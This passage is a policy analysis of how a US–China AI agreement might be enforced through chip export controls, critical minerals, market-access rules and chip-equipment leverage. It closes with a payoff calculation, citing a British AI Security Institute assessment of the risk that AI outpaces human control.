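The ozone treaty's members could punish outsiders because together they controlled most of the trade in CFCs. In AI, the two leading developers, the United States and China, themselves hold some of the strongest means of applying trade pressure. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. China controls critical minerals, including gallium and germanium, and had suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States only until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

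Each country can therefore hurt the other, which might help to sustain an agreement between the two. But both already use these measures in their trade dispute. A threat to cut off chips would deter China from breaking an AI agreement only if China expected to keep its supply by complying, and the American restrictions give it less reason to expect that.

Other countries have the most influence through access to their markets. The European Union, Canada and Australia could refuse to let companies sell models that independent evaluators had not tested, much as ports can enforce shipping rules on foreign vessels. This could work for products even if the developer's own government had left the agreement. It would not cover the unreleased models that METR described, because a company can use those to build their successors without selling anything abroad.

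Countries that supply chip-making equipment could have leverage over those models, because a developer needs new chips to expand. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all have companies that the industry would struggle to replace. But all three countries depend on the United States for trade or defence, and after the threats over the shipping framework they would have reason to expect retaliation if they used that leverage.

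Some governments may decide that leaving an agreement is dangerous even if nobody punishes them for it. Suppose a state expects to gain 50 by racing ahead and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Leaving is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 5 percentage points. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", which suggests he would estimate a small increase. Britain's AI Security Institute, though highly uncertain, believes that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, and sees "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A government that accepted the British assessment might stay in an agreement without penalties, as long as it thought its rivals accepted the assessment too.
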